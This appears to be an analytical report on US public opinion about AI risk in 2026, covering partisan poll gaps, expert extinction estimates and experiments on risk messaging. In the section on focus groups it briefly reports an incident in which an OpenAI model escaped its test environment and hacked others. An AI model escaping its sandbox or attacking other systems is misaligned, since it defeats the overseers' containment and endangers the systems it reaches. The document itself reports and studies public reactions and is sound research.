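The parties may have split over AI risk in September 2026, when AI executives were warning about their own products and President Trump was dismissing the danger. A comparison of two polls on inequality seems to support this. In December 2025, Fox News found that more than four in ten in each party expected AI to increase income inequality, and described this as rare bipartisan agreement. Ten months later, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that it would.

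But Fox asked registered voters whether inequality would rise, fall or stay the same, while ABC News and its partners asked all adults how high the risk was. Someone can expect a modest increase in inequality without calling it a high risk. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a mid-September CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, which found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. The gap probably widened in the autumn, but only a third round of the Annenberg questions, or another repeated survey, could confirm it.

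### Extinction and the wording of the question

The share of Americans who say they fear a catastrophe depends heavily on the question. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, 33% of adults called the risk of extinction high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

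All three results could describe the same public. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% should say it is unlikely and may still be very concerned. A campaigner who quotes the 73% and a skeptic who quotes the 27% are citing answers to different questions, and those figures differ by much more than any gap between the political parties.

A September poll for Politico by the research firm Public First gave people several levels of risk to choose from. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) sorts the answers of its 2,064 subjects by their vote in the 2024 presidential election:

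| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Significant | 26% | 17% | +9 |
| Moderate | 29% | 27% | +2 |
| *At least moderate* | 72% | 61% | +11 |

People certain of disaster were equally common on both sides. The sides differed in how many people thought the risk serious but not certain. If "significant" or worse is close to what ABC News and its partners meant by "high," the gap was 9 points in this poll and 16 points in theirs a month later. Sampling error and wording could explain why the two gaps differ.

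The 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some questions in the October poll went to only half the sample. Even if this question was one of them, and about 380 people from each party answered it, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points either way.

We can roughly compare this gap with the division over climate change. If worry about extinction follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party, the two averages must be about 0.45 standard deviations apart for 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans to be above the same threshold. In Kahan's 2012 climate survey, the two main cultural types were 1.25 standard deviations apart. Part of the contrast arises because cultural types differ more than parties do. But for AI to be as divisive as climate change was, the gap between cultural types on AI would have to be nearly three times the gap between parties.

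### Which dangers divide Democrats from Republicans

The next table compares the parties on different dangers. The October figures are the share who saw a high risk, and the Annenberg figures are the share who expected a negative effect over the next ten years, so the levels can't be compared between the two polls.

| Danger | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater economic inequality | ABC News, October 2026 | 66% | 36% | +30 |
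| Environment | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 58% | 37% | +21 |
| Human extinction | ABC News, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| Jobs | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 66% | 50% | +16 |
| People unable to decide without AI | ABC News, October 2026 | 68% | 55% | +13 |
| Accuracy of online news | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 57% | 45% | +12 |
| Children's safety online | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 66% | 57% | +9 |
| Privacy and data security | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 74% | 65% | +9 |

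Democrats are more worried than Republicans about every danger listed. The parties disagree most about inequality and the environment, which they argued about long before chatbots, and least about privacy and children. Each Annenberg gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so neighboring rows may belong in a different order, but the gaps at the top are clearly larger than those at the bottom.

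The partisan gap over AI's effect on the environment may also be growing. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about this effect, compared with about four in ten Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The share of Democrats was up from about half in 2025.

Cultural cognition explains the top of the table well, since egalitarians should readily believe that a new industry will worsen inequality. Personal interest explains it less well, because similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality. But a simpler explanation also fits, which is that Democrats think most things big companies do, including AI, increase inequality.

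Worry about jobs is partly a practical matter. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Democrats may simply be more likely to work in occupations where they expect AI to replace people. A test of the theory would have to compare Democrats and Republicans who do the same kind of work.

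People in both parties seem to worry about AI misuse. Majorities in each party, and 73% of all adults, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A year earlier, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. These results are consistent with the theory, since people of every outlook can fear criminals and foreign enemies without criticizing American business.

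Loss of control is harder to classify. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but the parties were 16 points apart when the question was about extinction. People can support human control without giving anything up or blaming anyone, whereas saying that the risk of extinction is high implies that a large American industry is endangering everyone. Hierarchical individualists should therefore find the claim about extinction much harder to accept.

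AI bias could divide people in a different way, because Republicans and Democrats may mean different things by it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes Trump's executive order against "woke AI" as his most notable regulation of the technology up to then. A Republican worried about left-wing chatbots and a Democrat worried about racial discrimination could give the same answer to a poll question about bias.

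Attitudes to science predicted opinions of AI's benefits better than party did. Eom and colleagues scored people on the "cultural authority of science," which combines trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Among high scorers, 36.6% expected AI to bring large benefits to society, compared with 18.0% of low scorers. Democrats and Republicans differed by only 2 points. Similarly, in surveys of nanotechnology, general attitudes to science were the most consistent predictor of opinion. The AI result is partly circular, however, because anyone who thinks technology benefits society will tend to think AI does too.

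### Where political leaders stand

Neither party began with a fixed position. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill and threatened to withhold $500 million in federal funding from states that passed such laws. Eichen and colleagues report that attorneys general and legislators from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

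Republicans kept trying to block state AI laws, and in September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium. Democratic leaders were slow to take up the issue. In December, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries declined to take a position on blocking state laws, and the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll to pressure him. It found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted their congressional leaders to fight the Republican effort. Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to put enough emphasis on safety.

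By September 2026 the positions were clearer. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted the United States to lead the race with China. He called warnings about AI a "hoax," but then met technology executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary "constitution" to police themselves. This let him respond to public worry without accepting new regulation.

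The sides still don't match the parties. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump and a hero of the nationalist right, were both on the program of a September forum in Washington, and both wanted a tougher response to the AI companies. The industry is divided too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for developers to pace their work. Yet The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation.

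### Has concern about AI become a party badge?

The clearest evidence that opinions about AI are becoming signs of group membership, as in Kahan's later account, concerns confidence in the government, not views of the technology. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats between 2024 and February 2026, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. This share was 16 points higher among Republicans in 2024, under Joe Biden, and 13 points higher among Democrats in 2026, under Trump. Opinion of AI itself can't have caused this reversal, since people in both parties had seen the same advances, and respondents were mostly judging the administration.

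Democrats and Republicans also diverged in their views of the companies. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 65% and 53%. This 13-point change in the gap is better evidence that opinion on AI is a badge of party identity, because the question doesn't mention the government. But Democrats may have been reacting to executives' friendly relations with Trump.

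Loyalty to Trump also divides Republicans. In the October poll, 80% of those who identified with his "Make America Great Again" movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. That gap isn't surprising, since the question is about Trump. The movement's views on data centers are more telling, as 53% of its supporters favored building more of them in the country, compared with 30% of all adults. Trump had campaigned for data centers, and his supporters may have followed him, or people who like industrial growth may have been drawn to both him and data centers.

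Left and right divide moderately over policies that would slow AI down. In the Politico poll, 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right favored a pause in development, while 28% on the left and 40% on the right wanted development to continue. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans gave higher priority than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, which are Trump's arguments against slowing down. In a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 75% of each party preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to compete with China. But the question described caution as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so few people in either party had reason to object.

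Worry about AI does not yet appear to be a marker of Democratic identity, because most Republicans share the policy views that go with it. In October 2026, 54% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 58% opposed a new data center in their community. Voters also haven't decided which party the issue belongs to. When Fox News (2026) made registered voters choose in April, 51% preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. In October, when people could reject both parties, 49% trusted neither.

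AI also matters too little to most voters to be a good test of loyalty. Only 6% of those in Jain's survey named it as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. People can hardly judge their neighbors by an opinion that rarely comes up. This could change quickly if candidates start to attack each other over AI, and many people care so little about the issue that they are free to adopt whatever position their party settles on.

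By October 2026, neither concern nor confidence about AI had become a sign of party loyalty, but both were closer to becoming one than attitudes to nanotechnology ever were. A president had called the danger a hoax, and his opponents had begun to campaign on AI risk. Kahan's team had to use fictional news stories to simulate that kind of conflict over Zika.

### Public awareness in 2006 and 2026

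The largest difference from the nanotechnology experiments is that far more people already know of AI. In December 2006, 81% of Kahan's subjects had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In the summer of 2026, only 5% of Annenberg's respondents had heard nothing about AI, and 19% had heard a little. Nearly four in five had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Pew, which asked specifically about chatbots, found that 49% of adults used them in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024.

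AI allows a second test of the familiarity hypothesis, this time with a technology that the public has come to know. As with nanotechnology, the people who know it best like it most. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But familiarity may not be the cause in either case, since people who dislike a technology have a reason to avoid it.

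The national trend is better evidence of how familiarity affects opinion, and it does not support the hypothesis. The share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Over the same period, the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed at 50% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, that share rose from 42% to 55%, although younger adults use ChatGPT far more than older ones do.

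Greater awareness also changes what an experiment can measure. Many subjects in 2006 had probably never read more about nanotechnology than the two paragraphs they were given. People who read two paragraphs about AI now have already had years of news, arguments and personal experience, so we should expect the text to have a smaller effect. They may also know what Trump or Sanders thinks, and can react to the politics even if the text doesn't mention it.

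Opinions about AI are not fixed, though. Annenberg compared its respondents' answers in the two waves and found a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the movement is random variation in how people answer the same question twice. People can also know chatbots well without knowing the arguments about catastrophe. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day to write emails may never have heard why a researcher thinks that a more capable system could escape human control, and may be almost as new to that subject as Kahan's readers were to nanoparticles.

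## What messages about AI catastrophe do to opinion

Researchers can inform the public about AI catastrophe with an expert-baseline message. To write one, they find out what experts believe about a danger, then explain what the public doesn't know and correct what it has wrong. Experiments suggest that warnings about AI catastrophe make people slightly more worried on average. There is much less evidence on whether such warnings divide people, and much of that evidence comes from groups that want stronger regulation.

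### How to write an expert-baseline message

The method comes from Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Our Mental Models Approach*. Their rule is that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but don't already, and they complain that communicators break it remarkably often. The work has five steps:

1. Researchers summarize what experts know in an influence diagram, a chart with arrows that show which factors affect which others.
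2. They interview members of the public to find out how people think the hazard works. These beliefs are the "mental models" of the title.
3. They survey a larger sample to learn how common each gap or mistake is.
4. They write a message that deals with the most important ones.
5. They test the message on readers and revise it.

*Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2012), another chapter of the same book, explains that experts come first because an authoritative message has to reflect what experts understand. The interviews matter just as much. People overestimate how well they understand one another, and do so more when their backgrounds and experience differ, according to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* in Issues in Science and Technology. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts the method for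 public decisions about emerging technologies.

For AI catastrophe, one branch of the diagram might start with the abilities and goals a system acquires in training, continue through the access people give it to computers and money, and end with whether anyone notices dangerous behavior in time to stop it. Another branch might cover people who use AI to build weapons. The interviews would show which of these links the public has never considered.

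Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified.

However, people can know what AI researchers think and still disagree with them because they have different priorities. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing,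 given by 36% of the opponents, was that other priorities were more important, particularly climate change.

### Experts disagree about the probability

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median estimate as 5% and the mean as 16.2%.

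The large difference between the median and the mean shows how widely the answers vary. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the lower half averaged no more than 5%. For everyone together to average 16.2%, the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4%:

(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4

A campaigner could truthfully write that researchers' average estimate of the risk is about one in six, while a skeptic could cite the same survey to say that at least half of them put it at 5% or less. Readers of the two messages would get very different impressions. They might also assume that both numbers refer to extinction alone, although the question included a permanent loss of power. The answers are three years old, so a message written now would need newer ones.

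Prominent experts disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. The estimates come from a web page kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and don't show how many experts hold each view.

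Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He found one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent beyond their control. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned.

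Field's finding could mean that experts would worry more if they studied the arguments. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to study them. The nanotechnology polls have the same self-selection problem.

His survey shows that the choice of experts could change the message. A survey of safety specialists would probably produce a higher number than a survey of machine learning researchers in general. Readers who dislike the result could reasonably object that the researchers had surveyed the wrong people. Kahan found that people tend to see someone as an expert when that person agrees with their own group, but even someone without this bias would find it hard to decide who counts as an expert on AI.

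A single probability can also make experts seem to disagree more than they do. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires four things to happen: developers build a powerful enough system, it acquires goals that nobody intended, people fail to notice, and they fail to stop it. An expert who gives each step an 80% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 41% (0.8⁴). One who gives each step a 50% chance gets about 6% (0.5⁴). They might agree about how a catastrophe would happen and which steps are worth preventing, yet headline writers would call one an alarmist and the other a skeptic.

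An honest message would therefore explain the steps and then report the range of opinion. It might read: "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or less. The average was 16%, because some gave much higher answers." An even better message would give the share of researchers whose answers were above several levels, such as 10% and 50%.

Unlike the climate message, an expert-baseline message about AI might make some people less worried. Someone who assumes that most AI researchers expect disaster would learn that the median answer was 5%. The message is meant to give people an accurate picture, whether or not it alarms them, though a campaigner might see a drop in worry as a failure.

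### What headlines about extinction do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on catastrophe messages, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, an online research panel. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

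Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various kinds of harm.

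The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| AI's perceived capability to cause | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| Existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| Existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
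| Immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| Immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| Immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |

The headlines made existential risks seem somewhat more possible but did not make immediate risks seem less possible. The first two effects are 6% to 7% of the full scale, and the third is about 3%. For comparison, a one-sentence message that 97% of climate scientists agree moved people's own views by 1.3% to 3.3% of the scale. The five alarming headlines had a somewhat larger but still modest effect.

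The question also combines two beliefs. Someone could believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still think one very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

The researchers selected samples balanced between left and right, but their main results are averages across all participants, which can't show whether the headlines divided people. The data are public, so others could check.

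In an older experiment by Brewer and Wilson, Americans who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box." Pictures alone, including ones of menacing AIs from films, did not influence opinion.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares tested a much longer message, although not in a controlled experiment. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke to about 180 people for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

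Both before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People who said they had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People with different levels of knowledge had started with similar estimates, but their estimates diverged after they heard the same conversation. Cultural bias isn't needed to explain this, because someone who already knows the arguments learns less from hearing them again.

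The evidence is weak. The study had no control group, and people answered the second time just after hearing a speaker who wanted them to worry. They reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so those most impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk. An audience that starts with an average estimate of 50% is very different from the general public.

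Kestin and Soares did not ask about party or values. But at the event, an hour of argument, much of it from an advocate, changed the answers of only about four in ten people in a receptive audience, so we should expect a one-paragraph message to have less effect.

### Do liberals and conservatives respond differently?

Advocates have tested messages on people from both sides of politics to learn what will win support. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and two partners asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

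Messages about existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The researchers think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating to dangers they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't measure any of them, or whether the messages changed anyone's opinion. When people must rank messages, one has to come last, even if all of them make people more concerned.

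The result for weapons is more relevant to division. Trump voters preferred these messages, which fits cultural cognition's prediction that hierarchs will readily accept a danger that comes from enemies. Conservatives might therefore accept a message about terrorists who use AI to make a virus more readily than one about companies that lose control of their products. But an honest expert-baseline message can't leave out loss of control just because people prefer messages about another danger.

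The research firm Engagious looked for arguments that would build support for AI regulation among both liberals and conservatives. In its focus groups in July and August 2026, participants recorded their reactions as they heard a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that develop AI. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

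For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that the change made the message considerably more persuasive, and that participants no longer found catastrophic risks implausible. This suggests that a real event may persuade people who don't trust the messengers.

But it isn't a controlled comparison. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, including an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction. Nobody assigned participants at random to hear about the executives or the incident, and the groups were presumably small. A proper test would give both versions to liberals and conservatives at the same time.

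People also supported the specific policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more easily than "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men feared that China would ignore any rules. So a message could change what people think about extinction without changing their policy preferences, as the climate consensus message mostly did.

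The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, comes closer to presenting both sides. Most of its policy questions paired a proposal with the strongest objection to it. Still, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation.

Which party was more favorable depended on the proposal. Democrats were 6 points more favorable to government-led standards, while Republicans were 9 points more favorable to national-security testing and 11 points more favorable to export controls. Given the sample size and the poll's margin of error, a party gap has to be about 10 points to stand out from chance, so only the gap on export controls clearly does. These are also different policies, not different descriptions of the same one. The poll suggests that arguments about AI can appeal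 to both parties, but it can't show what effect the arguments had because every respondent saw them.

### Who should deliver the warning?

In the 2007 nanotechnology experiment, the speakers' apparent values sometimes affected opinion more than the arguments did. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) describe a similar danger for AI, arguing that credible academics can help keep support from both parties, while technology executives and civil rights groups can provoke opposition. Their evidence comes from case studies of state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 and a survey of 129 state legislators. This evidence dates from before catastrophe became a prominent subject, and legislators know far more than most voters about who is lobbying for what.

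Executives who warn about AI also profit from it. Listeners might find them more believable for that reason, since companies don't normally call their own products dangerous, or might suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are. Hoes and Gilardi cite critics who think that talk of extinction serves technology companies by drawing attention away from present harms.

Engagious found that conservatives were less receptive to the July script than liberals were. On a simple reading of cultural cognition, they should have been more receptive, because conservatives should trust business leaders more than liberals do. Conservatives may have distrusted these executives, or they may have disliked the warning so much that no speaker could have helped. We can't tell from the focus groups which explanation is right, because nobody heard the same warning from a different speaker.

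*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that Americans viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But the study also found that political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists less well, so conservatives have less of a partisan reason to reject what AI scientists say than what climate scientists say.

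Who delivers a message may not matter much when their politics aren't visible. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans on AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation, but whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. The labels gave only an occupation, whereas Kahan's fictional experts had book titles that made their politics obvious.

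For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements about AI by prominent people without naming the speakers. Of these voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 32% with investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws.

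The researchers could have measured the speakers' influence by also showing the statements with names to a random half of voters and comparing the responses. Democrats, for example, might have agreed less with Hawley's words if they had known he said them. In a separate experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Because the experiment measured support for candidates, it doesn't show how politicians affect opinions of AI.

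Public statements can avoid tying a warning to one party by recruiting signatories from both, as the October 2025 statement on superintelligence did. Readers can't infer from such a warning which side the speaker belongs to, so the statement partly resembles the mixed condition of the 2007 experiment, in which the cultural gaps almost disappeared.

But the 2007 experiment put experts with different values on both sides of the question, and it never tested the same warning coming from people with opposed values. Such a coalition should be more persuasive if readers notice the signatories they trust, but it could be less persuasive if they notice the ones they despise. Even a varied list of signatories doesn't show what share of experts agree, because hundreds of researchers can sign a statement that thousands of others reject or have never seen.

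### What each theory predicts

An experiment that showed people experts' estimates of the risk would distinguish between several theories that the evidence on nanotechnology and climate change has not ruled out. Suppose egalitarian communitarians initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% on average, and hierarchical individualists put it at 15%. Both groups then read that at least half of researchers put it at 5% or less and that the researchers' average estimate is 16%.

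If people simply learn from experts, both groups should move toward the same figure. If each moves a third of the way toward 16%, the averages become about 25% and 15%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.

If values bias how people read the evidence, each group can find support for its view in the message. Egalitarian communitarians might focus on the experts who give high estimates and rise to 35%. Hierarchical individualists might remember only the 5% and fall to 11%, so the gap grows to 24 points. A truthful account of expert disagreement may be easier to read selectively than a consensus message, because it contains numbers that suit both groups.

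If groups update in parallel, the gap between them would stay about the same. Kahan's revised theory also predicts that the message alone would divide people little, but that it would divide them more if hostile political commentary came with it.

| Theory | Effect of the message alone on the gap | Effect of adding political attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from experts | Shrinks | Little further change |
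| Parallel updating | Stays about the same | Little further change |
| Kahan's original account | Grows | May grow further |
| Kahan's revised account | Stays about the same | Grows |

If AI messages work as the climate messages did, they will change readers' beliefs about what experts think much more than readers' own worry or support for regulation. Researchers therefore have to measure all three separately.

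### An experiment that could decide

An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could test most of these predictions. The first group would read about something unrelated, and the second would read only the expert-baseline message. The third would read that message with political attacks, such as a Republican calling the warning a hoax and a Democrat accusing Republicans of selling out to the industry. The fourth would read it with endorsements from well-known people in both parties.

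A few weeks before participants read the text, the researchers would record their worldview, party, estimate of the risk and beliefs about what experts think. Afterward, they would ask about the risk again, along with worry, support for specific policies and what the message said about expert opinion. If hierarchical individualists remember a lower number than egalitarian communitarians do, the two groups took different information from the same text. If they remember the same number but draw opposite conclusions, they must differ in how much they trust the experts or how they use the information.

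The experiment would have to be large. With two cultural types and two texts there are four cells. If each cell has *n* people and we measure opinion in standard deviations, the change in the gap has a standard error of 2/√*n*. For an 80% chance of a significant result on a two-tailed test at the 5% level, the true change, *d*, must be 2.8 times its standard error. This gives:

*n* = (5.6 / *d*)²

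| True change in the gap (standard deviations) | People per cell | People in four cells | Adults to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.35 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| 0.20 | 784 | 3,136 | 4,704 |
| 0.10 | 3,136 | 12,544 | 18,816 |

The last column assumes that about two-thirds of adults belong to one of the two main cultural types, as in the 2006 experiment. The column covers only two texts, so an experiment with all four would need twice as many people.

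An experiment would need 306 people per cell to detect a change as large as the 2006 estimate, about 0.32 standard deviations. That estimate was probably too high, so 0.2 would be a more sensible target. This would require about 9,400 adults for all four texts, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

Sample size also determines what researchers can conclude if they find no effect. With 256 people per cell, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap is about 0.25 standard deviations, so an estimate of zero would still be consistent with a fairly large division. With 784 people per cell the margin is 0.14, and with 3,136 it is 0.07.

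A cheaper first step would be to reanalyze Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. If they were split evenly among the four conditions and between left and right, each cell would have about 600 people, enough to detect a change as small as about 0.23 standard deviations in the gap between left and right. The headlines were one-sided, so the result would show whether alarming news divides people, but a balanced account of expert opinion might have a different effect.

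Researchers can't assign people's values at random, but *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), a registered trial, partly gets around this. It randomly assigns participants to think about their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither before they give their views on AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations. If people answer differently after thinking about their cultural identity, the identity they have in mind must have some influence on their views.

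The trial runs until November 2026 and concerns the economic and social consequences of AI, not catastrophe. With 600 participants, it would have about 100 per cell, enough to detect a difference of 0.56 standard deviations or more between the reactions of two identity groups. It would probably fail to detect a division as large as the one in the 2006 nanotechnology experiment.

The researchers should also survey the participants again after a month, when some will have talked to friends and seen politicians argue about AI. If the message divided participants at first but the division had disappeared by then, campaigners would have little reason to worry about the effect of a single reading. If the groups agreed at first but drifted apart after a month of ordinary news, a neutral message would have done little to prevent later political division.
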